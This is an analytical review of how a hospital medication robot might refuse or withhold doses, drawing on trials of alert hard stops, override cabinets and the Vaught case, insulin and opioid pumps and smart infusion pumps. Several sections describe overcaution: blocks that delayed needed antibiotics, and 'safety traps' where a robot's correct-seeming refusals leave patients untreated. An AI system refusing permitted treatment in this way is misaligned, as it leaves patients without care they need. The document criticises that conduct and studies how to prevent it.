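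If the blocked doctors had behaved like the others, about 26 of their 194 alerts would have produced the desired response. The block therefore changed about 85 decisions and caused four known delays, or one delay for every 21 changes. The trial didn't measure how many patients bled, so nobody can say whether the block did more good than harm. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, David Bates, a Boston doctor, argued in an editorial published with the trial that the patients who went without the antibiotic faced a greater risk than the combination would have posed.

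The measure of success was also poor. Doctors gave the desired response if they chose a safer antibiotic, but also if they closed the alert window, went to see another patient and forgot. Strom thought the delays probably happened in the second way, so a patient who never started the antibiotic may have counted as a success. The makers of a care robot could easily repeat this mistake by assuming that every unchallenged refusal was right.

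Another difference between the groups was that a blocked doctor had to remember to phone the pharmacist, whereas in the usual practice the pharmacist phoned the doctor. A robot that refuses a dose should make the call itself and keep the request open until someone has settled it. The trial doesn't show how a block compares with an on-screen warning that doctors can dismiss, because neither group had one.

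The hospitals' ethics board first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously help that withholding it from half the doctors would be wrong. It agreed only on condition that someone monitored the patients, and this monitoring revealed the delays. Afterwards the hospitals went back to pharmacists' calls. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, some for good reasons, and a hospital can check such patients' clotting often. A block is poorly suited to a conflict with so many legitimate exceptions. Strom would keep hard stops for cases without an alternative, such as when a doctor orders a pregnant woman isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects.

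### Why people dismiss warnings

Soft stops rarely delay treatment for days, but clinicians dismiss most of them. Staff dismissed 95% at the two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients, and staff probably could not give proper thought to three warnings per drug.

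Many of these dismissals are correct, and many alerts about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm rest on theory or very low-quality data (Schneider, Punjani and colleagues, 2026, *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*). In a study by Karen Nanji's team at a large teaching hospital, described in Becker's Hospital Review, clinicians dismissed 73.3% of alerts. About 60% of those dismissals were appropriate, which means that clinicians wrongly dismissed about 29 of every 100 alerts. The share of appropriate dismissals varied widely by type of alert. According to PSNet, an American patient-safety site, nearly all dismissals of duplicate-drug warnings were appropriate, but most dismissals of warnings about kidney function or age were mistakes. For dose warnings, the appropriate share ranged from 44% to 89% across the studies in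 *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

The finding on duplicates is a problem for a robot whose main job is to catch them. It probably reflects crude rules that match drugs by class. A robot that judges each dose should raise fewer pointless objections, but nobody has shown how nurses would respond to it.

People often blame dismissals on alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many irrelevant warnings that they stop paying attention to any of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make dismissal a habit, so that clinicians also miss correct alarms. But researchers seldom measure fatigue itself. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure it.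 A high dismissal rate isn't enough to show fatigue, because clinicians may dismiss warnings that are wrong, or read every warning but misjudge one type of danger. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

A hospital could track how often nurses accept a robot's justified refusals. If they accept 90% in the first month and 60% six months later, they are probably getting tired of the refusals. If they accept 60% from the start, fatigue is a less likely cause, and the hospital should look first at how the robot explains its refusals.

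Warnings can do some good even when people dismiss most of them. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. Only 8 of the 13 randomised trials found this benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs, and most of the studies failed the reviewers' quality criteria. Only 11 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found an improvement. According to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the American health research agency AHRQ, studies usually measure either the benefits of alerts or their harms. This makes the net effect hard to estimate, which is part of why Strom's trial is so valuable.

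Emily Powers and colleagues reviewed research on hard stops. According to TechTarget, they concluded that hard stops have an important role but need careful testing with users and a check for possible harms. One study in their review suggested that staff accepted its hard stops because they were rare.

It may be better to show people the relevant fact before they ask for anything. Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, tested a simple version in a Boston emergency department. The software outlined an order's checkbox in red if someone had already placed that order during the patient's visit. Unintended duplicates fell by 49% for laboratory tests and by 40% for scans. There was no clear change for medicines, with 225 duplicates in the year before and 287 in the year after. Duplicate drug orders were rare to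 begin with, so the data are compatible with anything from a halving to more than a doubling.

The outline also appeared only when the drug, dose and route were identical, so it would not have connected paracetamol with co-codamol, or 5 mg of morphine with 2 mg. A robot could show something more useful on its screen as the nurse approaches, such as "paracetamol: last dose 14:00, next possible 20:00". Reading this takes her almost no time, and the robot may then not need to refuse anything.

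### A ladder of responses

Hospitals can use different kinds of stop for different conflicts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital whose software has three levels. A reminder only informs the doctor. A warning requires the doctor to change the prescription or give a reason for keeping it, and at the mandatory level the doctor has to change it. In 2024 the software flagged 123,914 prescriptions. Of these, 1% of those with a reminder were stopped, 54% of those with a warning, and 97% of those at the mandatory level.

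These figures overstate the effect of firmness alone, because the hospital used different levels for different problems. They also don't show how many of the stopped prescriptions should have been stopped. Still, a notice alone did strikingly little. Asking for a reason also stopped few prescriptions when doctors gave one, since 97% of those with a written reason went through. The hospital used the mandatory level for fewer than 3% of flagged prescriptions, which seems about right for a robot too.

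A robot could have four levels:

| Response | What the robot does | Conflicts it suits | How staff can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Hands over the medicine and mentions the conflict | Paracetamol ten minutes before the gap ends; a second adrenaline injection for anaphylaxis | They don't need to |
| Ask for confirmation | Holds the medicine until the nurse answers a specific question | An earlier dose that nobody saw the patient take; a drug pair that needs a recent blood pressure reading | The nurse gives the missing fact |
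| Pause and call | Holds the medicine and calls someone who can decide | A total above the daily maximum; twice the recorded dose of levodopa | A pharmacist or the prescriber approves it; for some drugs, the hold also has a time limit |
| Block | Holds the medicine until the order or the record changes | Weekly methotrexate for the second time in a week; a wristband that doesn't match the order | The prescriber enters a new order and a pharmacist approves it, or the nurse scans the right patient |

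The first two responses in the table are soft stops and the others are hard stops. A conflict belongs at the bottom of the table only if hardly any patient needs an exception and a delay does little harm. Weekly methotrexate for arthritis meets both conditions. The warfarin combination meets neither, so it would fit "pause and call", which is roughly what the Philadelphia hospitals went back to, with a pharmacist making the call.

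The right response to the same kind of conflict can also depend on the evidence. For the co-codamol, the robot should pause and call if a nurse watched the patient take every earlier dose, but ask first if any of those doses is in doubt. A pause works only if someone answers the call, so overnight in a hospital without a night pharmacist, a pause is in practice a block. A hospital that can't staff the calls should leave more of these conflicts at the first two levels, or find someone else for the robot to phone.

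The confirmation question has to be about a fact the nurse can check, such as "Did the patient take the 14:00 tablets?", because it is too easy to tap "yes" to "Are you sure?" The nurse could still answer without checking, but a wrong answer would then be in the record under the nurse's name.

A single rule set at the wrong level can also overwhelm staff. When pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital changed the dose rule for one children's nasal spray, the number of flagged prescriptions for it rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Doctors withdrew or changed most of the prescriptions flagged for the spray that year, so the new rule may well have been a good one. But a similar change to a robot's rules, at the "pause and call" level, could produce about a hundred phone calls a day. Before moving a rule up a level, a hospital should run it silently for a few weeks and count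 how often it would have stopped a dose.

### What the robot should say

A robot can be persuasive even when it has no good reason to object. In experiments by Briggs and Scheutz, participants saw a small humanoid robot finish building a tower of red soda cans, then told it to knock down that tower and others of different colours. The robot knocked down the others when asked but protested about the red one. It acted distressed if the person kept insisting, and gave in after three repeated requests. Briggs and colleagues report that almost everyone who faced a protest while other towers were still standing sent the robot to one of those instead, and that between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot had run out of refusals. The effect also appeared with a robot that didn't look human and with written protests.

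A hidden operator controlled the robot, and nothing important depended on the cans. A nurse with a patient in pain has much stronger reasons to insist. Even so, the result should concern designers, because people gave way to a show of feeling about a harmless instruction. If a medication robot protested in the same way, nurses might give up on correct doses. The robot should state the evidence in the same calm voice each time and never act upset.

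The tone should also suit the seriousness of the problem. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) showed online volunteers videos in which someone asks the robot Pepper either for a hint in a board game or to look for money in another player's wallet. Pepper responds with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me…?") or an outright rebuke. Viewers found the rebuke too harsh for the hint request and liked the robot less after it. They found the question too mild for the wallet request, but it did not clearly make the robot less likeable.

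Those requests were improper, but a nurse who asks for a duplicate dose has usually made an honest mistake or knows something the robot doesn't, so she doesn't deserve a rebuke. The robot can explain the problem without blaming her by saying, "That would make 5 grams of paracetamol since eight last night, and the limit is 4." Saying "You have requested an unsafe dose" is less informative and may be wrong.

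Politeness can make a refusal unclear. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that a robot that asks for clarification about an unacceptable request, without rejecting it, can worsen people's judgement. At a bedside, "Would you like me to check with the pharmacist?" sounds like an offer the listener can decline. If the robot will withhold the tablets until the pharmacist answers, it should say so.

### From the refusal to a decision

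The steps below use the co-codamol request at 16:00 as an example. They are a proposal based on the evidence about prescribing, and no trial appears to have tested them on a robot.

1. **The robot gives its decision and the reason.** "I'm holding the co-codamol. With the paracetamol she has had, it would make 5 grams in 24 hours, and the limit is 4. Did she take the two o'clock tablets?"
2. **The screen shows the evidence.** It lists the four earlier doses with their times, who recorded them and whether anyone watched the patient take them. It also shows 20:00 as the earliest time for the next dose. The nurse can then spot a wrong entry, which she couldn't do if the robot only announced a total.
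3. **The nurse corrects the record or says that she can't.** If she finds the 14:00 tablets still by the bed, she takes them away and enters the dose as not given, and the robot hands over the co-codamol. No call is necessary.
4. **The robot calls a named person.** If the nurse doesn't know, the robot phones the ward pharmacist and sends the same list, along with the patient's weight, kidney result and pain score. The pharmacist should be able to decide without opening another system. The nurse can go on with her work, and the robot keeps the request open.
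5. **The robot tries someone else.** If the pharmacist hasn't answered after three minutes, it calls the on-call pharmacist and then the prescriber. It tells the nurse whom it is calling and when the time limit will run out.
6. **The person who answers makes a decision.** The pharmacist can approve the dose, confirm the refusal or ask the prescriber for another painkiller. The robot records the name, the decision and the reason, and tells the nurse.

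The three minutes are a guess, but the time limit for the whole process can be based on estimated harm. In the earlier levodopa example, a double dose was ten times as bad as a ten-minute delay and as bad as a two-hour one. If the harm from waiting grows steadily between those points and there is a 20% chance that the dose is wrong, then after about 28 minutes a refusal is expected to do as much harm as it prevents. The robot should offer to release the levodopa before then, perhaps after 20 minutes, and sooner still if the dose was already late when the nurse asked for it.

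Designers have to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. At the Shanghai hospital, the software sent a prescription with a written reason to a pharmacist if one was online, and issued it if the pharmacist didn't reply within 30 seconds. Pharmacists missed that limit for 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions in the review process, or about one in five. Releasing the drug by default keeps treatment moving, but prescriptions go through unreviewed when the pharmacist is busy. Holding it by default could cause three-day delays like those in Strom's trial.

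The default should therefore depend on the drug. After the time limit, the robot should offer the levodopa with a warning but keep holding the methotrexate. The default for co-codamol is harder to choose, because one extra gram of paracetamol will probably do no harm to a well-nourished adult but could harm a frail patient who has been near the daily limit for days. The robot might keep holding it and ask the on-call doctor for a painkiller without paracetamol. Whatever the default, an unanswered request should stay on the nurse's list and pass to the next shift.

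If an order itself exceeds the limit, a pharmacist should review it, not the prescriber. Pharmacists in Shanghai objected to 220 prescriptions, and doctors rejected the objection in 60 cases. The rules let doctors do this if they write down a reason, and 58 of those 60 prescriptions were dispensed. It would be safer for a robot to send such a disagreement to a senior doctor, who can usually settle it quickly. If the drug is urgent, the treating doctor should be able to collect it and give it in person while the senior doctor decides.

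### Safety traps

A robot can be right every time it refuses and still leave the patient without treatment. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this problem mathematically as a game between a leader, such as a blind person, and a follower, such as their guide dog. The leader proposes an action, and the follower obeys or disobeys. The leader can tell which actions will reach the goal but not which of the others are harmful, while the follower can tell both. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader proposes something else.

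The leader scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower scores 1 for each harmful action it refuses and −1 for refusing a harmless action or obeying a harmful one, but nothing for reaching the goal. A safety trap is a set of situations in which no available action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. If the leader proposes ten harmful actions in such a trap, the follower refuses them all and scores 10, while the leader scores 0 and could remain at 0 indefinitely.

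A nurse on a ward asks the robot for co-codamol, and it refuses because of the paracetamol in it. She asks for ibuprofen, and it refuses because the patient's kidneys are failing. She then asks for the as-needed morphine, and it refuses because the patient had some half an hour ago and the order allows it only every four hours. All three refusals follow the rules, and a robot scored on the harmful instructions it stops would score well, even though the patient is still in pain.

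Hornig and Mirsky prove that if the goal is reachable from the starting point, the leader and follower will reach it in a finite number of steps if both play well. The leader keeps proposing actions that lead to the goal, and the follower obeys because it loses a point whenever it refuses one. But the proof assumes the follower always knows which actions are harmful. A robot that mistakes a correct dose for an overdose will count each refusal as a success, so asking again won't help the nurse. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real AI systems make mistakes and that traps are then especially dangerous. They also assume that the surroundings don't change, but a patient's condition does.

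Hornig and Mirsky see an advantage in a follower that needs no reward for reaching the goal, because designers can then build it to look only for danger. That may suit a guide dog, whose handler can usually wait at the kerb, but it is a bad principle for medicines, because an untreated patient may be getting worse. The robot's score should include the harm from missed doses.

When a nurse on the ward can't use any of a patient's current orders, the solution usually comes from someone who can do more, such as a doctor, who can examine the patient and order a different drug or a nerve block. The robot should therefore track the patient's problem as well as the drug requests. After a second refusal for the same pain, it could call the prescriber with a different message, that the patient has a pain score of eight and none of the current orders can be used before 18:00.

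### When overruling becomes routine

Staff who meet too many obstacles work around them, which defeats the safeguard. For example, dispensing cabinets normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has approved the order, but an "override" button lets a nurse take some drugs without approval. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* cites studies in which nurses used the button often and without urgency. The reasons included avoiding a queue at the cabinet, confusion about when the rules allowed an override, and doctors entering prescriptions late.

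In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to a medication cabinet to get a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. The doctor had ordered Versed, and a pharmacist had approved it, but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. Vaught typed "VE", didn't find it, switched to override, searched again and selected vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. She injected it and left. Murphey died the next day. In 2022, a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

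Vaught admitted missing several signs. The vial's cap carried a warning about paralysis, and vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed, while midazolam is a liquid. She also told the state nursing board that nurses at the hospital used overrides every day because a new records system had caused delays at the cabinets. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that staff had solved those problems some weeks earlier. Both accounts may be true, since people who have used overrides every day for months are likely to keep using them after the delays end.

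In Strom's trial in Philadelphia, the block was so hard to pass that doctors gave up on drugs their patients needed, whereas in Nashville overriding the safeguard was so familiar that it no longer made anyone stop and think. Making a robot easier to overrule reduces the first danger but increases the second. Designers can do better than a midpoint by requiring a step that is easy in a real emergency but hard when someone wrongly believes there is one.

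Doctors sometimes need a paralysing drug such as vecuronium within a minute, to put a breathing tube into a patient who is suffocating. Because the drug stops the patient breathing, someone who can manage the airway must be at the bedside. The robot could announce "vecuronium, this will stop the patient breathing" and ask that person to confirm, which would take a few seconds in a real emergency. A nurse preparing an anxious patient for a scan would have nobody to ask, and would probably realise that the drug was wrong. The person confirming must be able to manage an airway, because a second person alone may not be enough: Vaught had a trainee nurse with her when she gave vecuronium by mistake.

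### The emergency release

The robot should hand over drugs such as adrenaline without requiring an override. For other drugs, a nurse needs a way to get the medicine within seconds in an emergency that the rules don't cover. A large button on the robot would work better than a menu. The nurse presses it and names the drug, and the robot repeats the generic name and the main danger aloud, then opens the compartment without waiting for a reason. Only a short list of drugs, such as vecuronium, should need a second person. The compartment also needs a mechanical key in case the robot loses power or its software freezes.

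When a nurse overrides the robot, it records the time, the nurse, the patient, the drug and the conflict it announced. It asks the nurse for the reason only after the patient is safe. A pharmacist reads each entry by the next working day and checks what happened to the patient. The review of dispensing cabinets mentions a proposal to link overrides to the reason for using the drug, which would help administrators find the technical faults that lead nurses to override.

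Suppose nurses on a ward use the release 40 times in a month, including 30 times at night for first doses of antibiotics that a pharmacist has not yet approved. They are using it because no pharmacist is available, not because they are careless. The hospital needs a pharmacist at night, or a rule that lets the robot hand over a first antibiotic dose without approval. If the hospital only tells the nurses to use the release less often, the delays will return.

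A release log can also become evidence against a nurse, as the cabinet's records did in Vaught's trial. Hospitals can't promise that prosecutors will never ask for it, but they can decide how their own managers use it. If nurses expect managers to punish them for what it contains, they will give "emergency" as the reason every time or fetch the drug from a drawer, and the pharmacists won't find out which refusals were wrong.

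## Learning from devices that already withhold drugs

Some insulin pumps automatically stop a running infusion about twice a day, and randomised trials suggest that this makes their wearers safer. Some opioid pumps pause when a patient's breathing slows, and some hospital infusion pumps reject doses above a set limit, but the evidence for these two is weaker. By the definitions that apply to robots, the insulin and opioid pumps override an instruction, while the hospital pumps refuse one.

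### Insulin pumps that stop when glucose is low

A person with type 1 diabetes can wear a pump that delivers rapid-acting insulin under the skin all day and a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes. If glucose falls to a set limit, often 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL), an alarm sounds. If the wearer doesn't respond, the pump stops for up to two hours and then resumes at the programmed rate, according to *Severe Hypoglycemia*. The wearer can also restart it by hand. The pause matters most at night, when people sleep through alarms. Low glucose that lasts two to four hours may lead to seizures, according to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*.

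The ASPIRE In-Home trial tested this feature for three months. In *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 247 people prone to low glucose at night to a pump that could suspend insulin delivery or one that couldn't. Both groups wore the same kind of sensor. People with the suspending pump had 31.8% fewer low episodes at night (1.5 a week, compared with 2.2). Four people in the comparison group had a severe episode and nobody in the suspension group did, but four is too few to prove much. Nobody in either group developed ketoacidosis.

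Half of the pauses lasted less than a minute and a half, presumably because the wearer heard the alarm and restarted the pump. Fewer than one in ten lasted the full two hours. Each person had a two-hour pause at night about once a week.

Glucose sometimes rose too high after those long pauses ended. When the insulin came back on, average glucose was 5.1 mmol/L, and a third of the readings were still below 3.9. Two hours later the average was 9.4, and 26% of the readings were above 11.1. Insulin under the skin takes time to act, so glucose keeps rising for a while after delivery resumes. Some of the rise may have come from food, which the researchers didn't record. Comparing the groups gives a fairer estimate of how much suspension raised glucose. Four hours after the start of a low episode at night, glucose averaged 9.0 mmol/L with suspension and 7.8 without it. The additional high glucose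 had no visible effect on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two or three months.

Medtronic, which makes the pump, paid for the trial. The sensor that triggered each pause also supplied the readings used to measure success. Such readings differ from a reference blood test by 13.6% on average, so a reading of 3.9 is typically off by about 0.5. Robot designers would have the same problem if they judged refusals using the medication record that triggered them.

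Later pumps stop delivering insulin before glucose is low. The MiniMed 640G suspends insulin if the glucose reading is within 3.9 mmol/L of the wearer's low limit and the software predicts that it will be within 1.1 mmol/L of that limit in 30 minutes. With a limit of 3.4 mmol/L, the pump would stop at a reading of 7.0 if glucose was falling fast enough to reach 4.5 in half an hour.

Bosi, Choudhary and colleagues (2019) tested this pump on 153 adults for six months in *Efficacy and safety of suspend-before-low insulin pump technology in hypoglycaemia-prone adults*. The group with predictive suspension had 1.1 episodes a week at or below 3.1 mmol/L, compared with 4.1 in the other group, and 3 severe episodes in total, compared with 18. Seven people in each group had high glucose recorded as an adverse event. These results look much better than ASPIRE's. But the comparison group had no continuous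 glucose readings, so some of the benefit may have come from the sensor and its alarms, and ASPIRE is the better guide to the effect of the pause itself.

Suspending insulin works too slowly to treat low blood glucose that has already begun, so the wearer still has to eat something sugary. If the pump then stays off, glucose can overshoot. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian position statement, therefore recommends that pregnant women who have taken sugar restart the pump as soon as their glucose is normal. It also recommends changing the insulin settings if the pump keeps stopping at the same time of day. Similarly, if a ward robot refuses a patient's four o'clock dose three days running, the order probably needs changing, and a pharmacist should review it before the fourth day.

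The newest pumps, known as automated insulin delivery systems, raise the dose as well as lower it. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 trials with 901 young people. Automated delivery kept their glucose in the target range for an extra 11.5% of the day, or about two and three-quarter hours, almost entirely by reducing high glucose. Time with low glucose fell by only about five minutes a day. *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* (Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 46 trials in people of all ages. The evidence gave moderate confidence that the more advanced systems reduce high glucose compared with an ordinary pump, but little confidence in any effect on low glucose.

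Pumps that can also give more insulin avoid the main drawback of suspension, but they may carry a rarer risk, ketoacidosis. Seven of the eight cases in Steiman de Visser and colleagues' trials were in the automated groups. The researchers estimate that the rate was 2.2 times as high in those groups, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 4.4. One plausible cause is a blocked or dislodged tube, which software can't make up for by changing the dose. Pump wearers also have no long-acting insulin to fall back on. In ASPIRE, three people with suspending pumps had a tube failure that led to very high glucose and ketones, the acids behind ketoacidosis, and nobody in the comparison group did.

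### Opioid pumps that pause when breathing slows

After an operation, a patient may have a pump that injects a small dose of morphine or a similar drug into a vein when the patient presses a button. The pump then does not respond to the button for a set period, usually 6 to 15 minutes according to Fazio and Firestone in *Fatal Patient Controlled Analgesia PCA Opioid Induced Respiratory Depression*. This lockout is about the simplest possible refusal rule because it depends only on the time since the last dose.

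Drowsiness also gives some protection, since a sleeping patient can't press the button. But a relative may press it instead, and some pumps also deliver a constant background dose. *Alaris® PCA module*, a training page for one commercial pump, lists button presses by others and undiagnosed conditions such as sleep apnoea among the risks that the pump's automatic pause addresses.

To trigger the pause, the usual design samples exhaled air through a thin tube under the patient's nose, and a monitor counts breaths from the carbon dioxide in that air, a method called capnography. If the rate falls below the hospital's limit, the pump stops and an alarm calls a nurse. Normally the nurse has to examine the patient before restarting the pump. Letting it restart by itself would be risky because the alarm may have woken the patient, whose breathing could slow again on falling back to sleep.

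A pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood, can also trigger the pause. It is easier to wear but reacts later, especially in patients on extra oxygen, whose blood may stay well oxygenated for some time after their breathing slows. The APSF Newsletter (2012), from an American anaesthesia safety foundation, calls capnography the earliest indicator of trouble. It also describes sensors that slip out of place, staff who don't use them and frequent false alarms. *PCA Overdose*, an older AHRQ PSNet commentary, describes breathing monitors as often too expensive or too prone to false alarms for ordinary wards, although oximeters were improving.

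A false reading from a sensor that only sounds an alarm wastes a nurse's time, but if the sensor also controls the pump, a false reading cuts off pain relief. Suppose one patient in 100 develops dangerously slow breathing during a day on the pump, and each patient's sensor slips or misreads twice that day. The pumps would make about 200 false stops for every justified one, so stopping on every low reading is worthwhile only if a justified stop prevents more than 200 times the harm that a false one causes. That may well be true if a nurse puts the sensor back within five minutes, but it is much less likely if the patient wakes at night and waits an hour in pain because the pump has stopped.

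A justified pause also prevents less harm than it might seem to, because the opioid already in the blood keeps working. The nurse who arrives to wake the patient or give naloxone probably does more good than the pause.

Requiring the reading to stay low for half a minute would remove some false pauses. The hardest case is when the monitor detects no breath, because this can mean either that the tube has slipped out of the nose or that the patient has stopped breathing. It would be sensible to stop the pump and call someone at once in either case, and to treat a slipped sensor as urgent because the patient will be in pain while the pump is stopped.

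Several research groups have used mathematical models to check the rules that such pumps follow. These formal methods let software examine every situation the model allows, not only those a tester thinks of. Much of the work uses shared example designs. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus* (2024) describes one, the Open PCA Pump Project, which the US Food and Drug Administration requested. The project covers doses that the patient or a clinician requests as well as the continuous infusion, and specifies how the pump should respond to each alarm.

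In another model, the pump may run no faster than the "keep vein open" rate when its alarm system detects a severe hazard. This rate is a trickle that stops the line from clotting, so that staff can still use it. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) checked whether any controller could satisfy all of this pump's requirements at once. Five of the pump's six parts passed, but the part that manages the infusion had a subtly incorrect requirement. A robot with hundreds of rules about doses, the gaps between them, and escalation could easily contain a similar mistake.

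Such a check depends on its assumptions about what people will do. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) models a pump that must give no drug after a power failure, and assumes that a nurse plugs it in, programs it, gives the treatment and then switches it off. The pump stayed safe when the nurse changed the settings along the way or switched it off early, but not when someone unexpectedly unplugged it. A robot might fail similarly if a nurse took the co-codamol from a drawer and gave it while the robot was still phoning the pharmacist, because an approval would then lead to a second dose.

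Because these models assume the alarm is correct, they can show that the pump will slow down when the alarm system reports a hazard, but not that the patient's breathing is actually slow. Most false pauses begin with an alarm that is wrong about the patient's breathing.

### Infusion pumps with dose limits

Most American hospitals now use "smart" infusion pumps for drugs given into a vein. These pumps take no measurements from the patient. The nurse selects the drug and enters the dose or rate, and the pump compares it with a list of limits called a drug library. A dose above a soft limit triggers a soft stop, which the nurse can override. If the dose is above a hard limit, the nurse has to enter a different dose or stop using the library. Most of these pumps also have a basic mode, which runs at whatever rate the nurse enters, with almost no checks.

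Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, analysed more than 370,000 infusion starts in a Cincinnati intensive care unit for newborns. Over three years, the hard limits stopped 160 attempts, some at up to 29 times the maximum dose. A dose that high could kill a baby, so a few real catches might justify the limits. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts and judged 15 to be true discrepancies. In the other five, nurses had probably set a high rate on purpose to fill the tubing quickly, which took an hour at the normal rate and 15 to 30 minutes at two to four times that rate. The nurses said they needed to save time when a baby was very ill, so in these cases the limit probably got in the way of urgent treatment.

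Nurses dismissed 79% of the warnings about doses above the soft maximum. They also used basic mode for 13% of starts, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids the unit used. A few babies accounted for many of the warnings. In one month, a single patient triggered three-quarters of all alerts, including all 415 for the opioid hydromorphone. That baby may have needed high doses. A robot should be able to store a higher limit that a pharmacist has approved for one patient until a set date, so that nurses don't have to justify it at every dose.

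*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of these pumps, covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps issued 33 alerts for every 100 infusions. Nurses dismissed 92.9% of the soft-limit warnings and 97.8% of the warnings that they were changing a rate by too much in one step. Many of these dismissals were probably reasonable, because clinicians adjust many infusions in large steps on purpose.

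Souza and colleagues also found "good catches", alerts after which the nurse changed the infusion, in about 3% of infusions. Hard limits produced 68% of these. But every attempt to exceed a hard limit counted as a catch, even if the nurse then switched to basic mode and ran the same dose. The data also can't show whether the original dose would have hurt anyone. All the authors work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer.

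An audit with a different method makes smart pumps look much less effective. In a hospital that used ordinary pumps, Husch and colleagues compared what each pump was delivering with what the doctor had ordered. They found the wrong rate in 37 cases and the wrong drug in 14, but estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors, according to *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*. A limit can stop a dose that would be wrong for almost anyone, but if the doctor orders 10 ml an hour and the nurse enters 20, the pump will accept it as long as 20 is normal for other patients. A robot that reads the patient's own order and earlier doses should catch more errors like these, which is probably its biggest advantage over a smart pump.

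Designers can test how many dosing errors a set of limits would miss before anyone uses it. For *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, researchers collected reports of wrong infusion rates in a newborn unit and turned them into test cases. They programmed pumps with two, five and ten times the right rate for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg. Doubled doses are usually the hardest to catch, because a limit low enough to stop them will also stop some patients' correct doses.

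### What made withholding workable

The table compares the three devices with a robot that fetches many kinds of medicine on a general ward.

| | Insulin pump with suspension | Opioid pump with automatic pause | Infusion pump with dose limits | General ward robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Glucose, every few minutes | Breathing rate or blood oxygen | None from the patient | Usually none; it relies on the record |
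| What the patient goes without | Up to two hours of insulin | Opioid until a nurse restarts the pump | An infusion or a change of rate | A whole dose |
| If nobody responds | Delivery resumes | The pump stays off | The infusion doesn't start at that dose | Designers must choose for each drug |
| Range of drugs | One | A few opioids | 158 in the Cincinnati library | Hundreds |
| Main evidence | Randomised trials | Formal models and hospital reports | Pump records and audits | None from routine use |

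The robot most obviously lacks a measured signal. An insulin pump's sensor measures glucose, which too much insulin can push dangerously low, and within an hour or two it shows whether pausing the insulin helped. No comparable measurement exists for a patient who wants co-codamol two hours after her paracetamol. Liver damage takes a day or more to show up in blood tests, so the robot has to rely on the medication record, despite its gaps and errors.

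The insulin pump's pause also withholds little insulin. Someone who needs 24 units of background insulin a day loses about two units in a two-hour suspension. If a robot refuses that person's once-daily injection of long-acting insulin and nobody follows it up, the person loses all 24. The ASPIRE results are therefore very weak evidence about the safety of refusing an injection, even for the same patient. With tablets, a robot could copy the short pause by putting a time limit on each refusal, but it couldn't copy the small reduction in dose, because it can't withhold a twelfth of a tablet.

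Automatic resumption is harder for a care robot than for an insulin pump. The pump is attached to its wearer, so it can restart insulin even if everyone sleeps through the alarm. When a robot reaches its time limit for withholding a dose, it can open a compartment or return to the bedside, but a nurse still has to give the patient the tablet. The robot should therefore record the dose as outstanding until someone confirms that the patient has taken it. If the drug is an opioid and the patient is hard to wake, the robot should instead copy the opioid pump and hold the dose until a nurse has seen the patient.

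The narrow task may matter as much as the sensor. With one drug and one rule, researchers could measure both the low glucose that suspension prevented and the high glucose it caused. Infusion pumps cover far more drugs, and the evidence on them is mostly counts of alerts. Of these devices, they are also the ones whose checks users most often dismiss or bypass. This must be partly because nobody can set limits for 158 drugs as carefully as for one, and a ward robot would need rules for many more. When a drug wasn't on the robot's list, nurses would get it from the drawer themselves, much as the Cincinnati nurses switched to basic mode.

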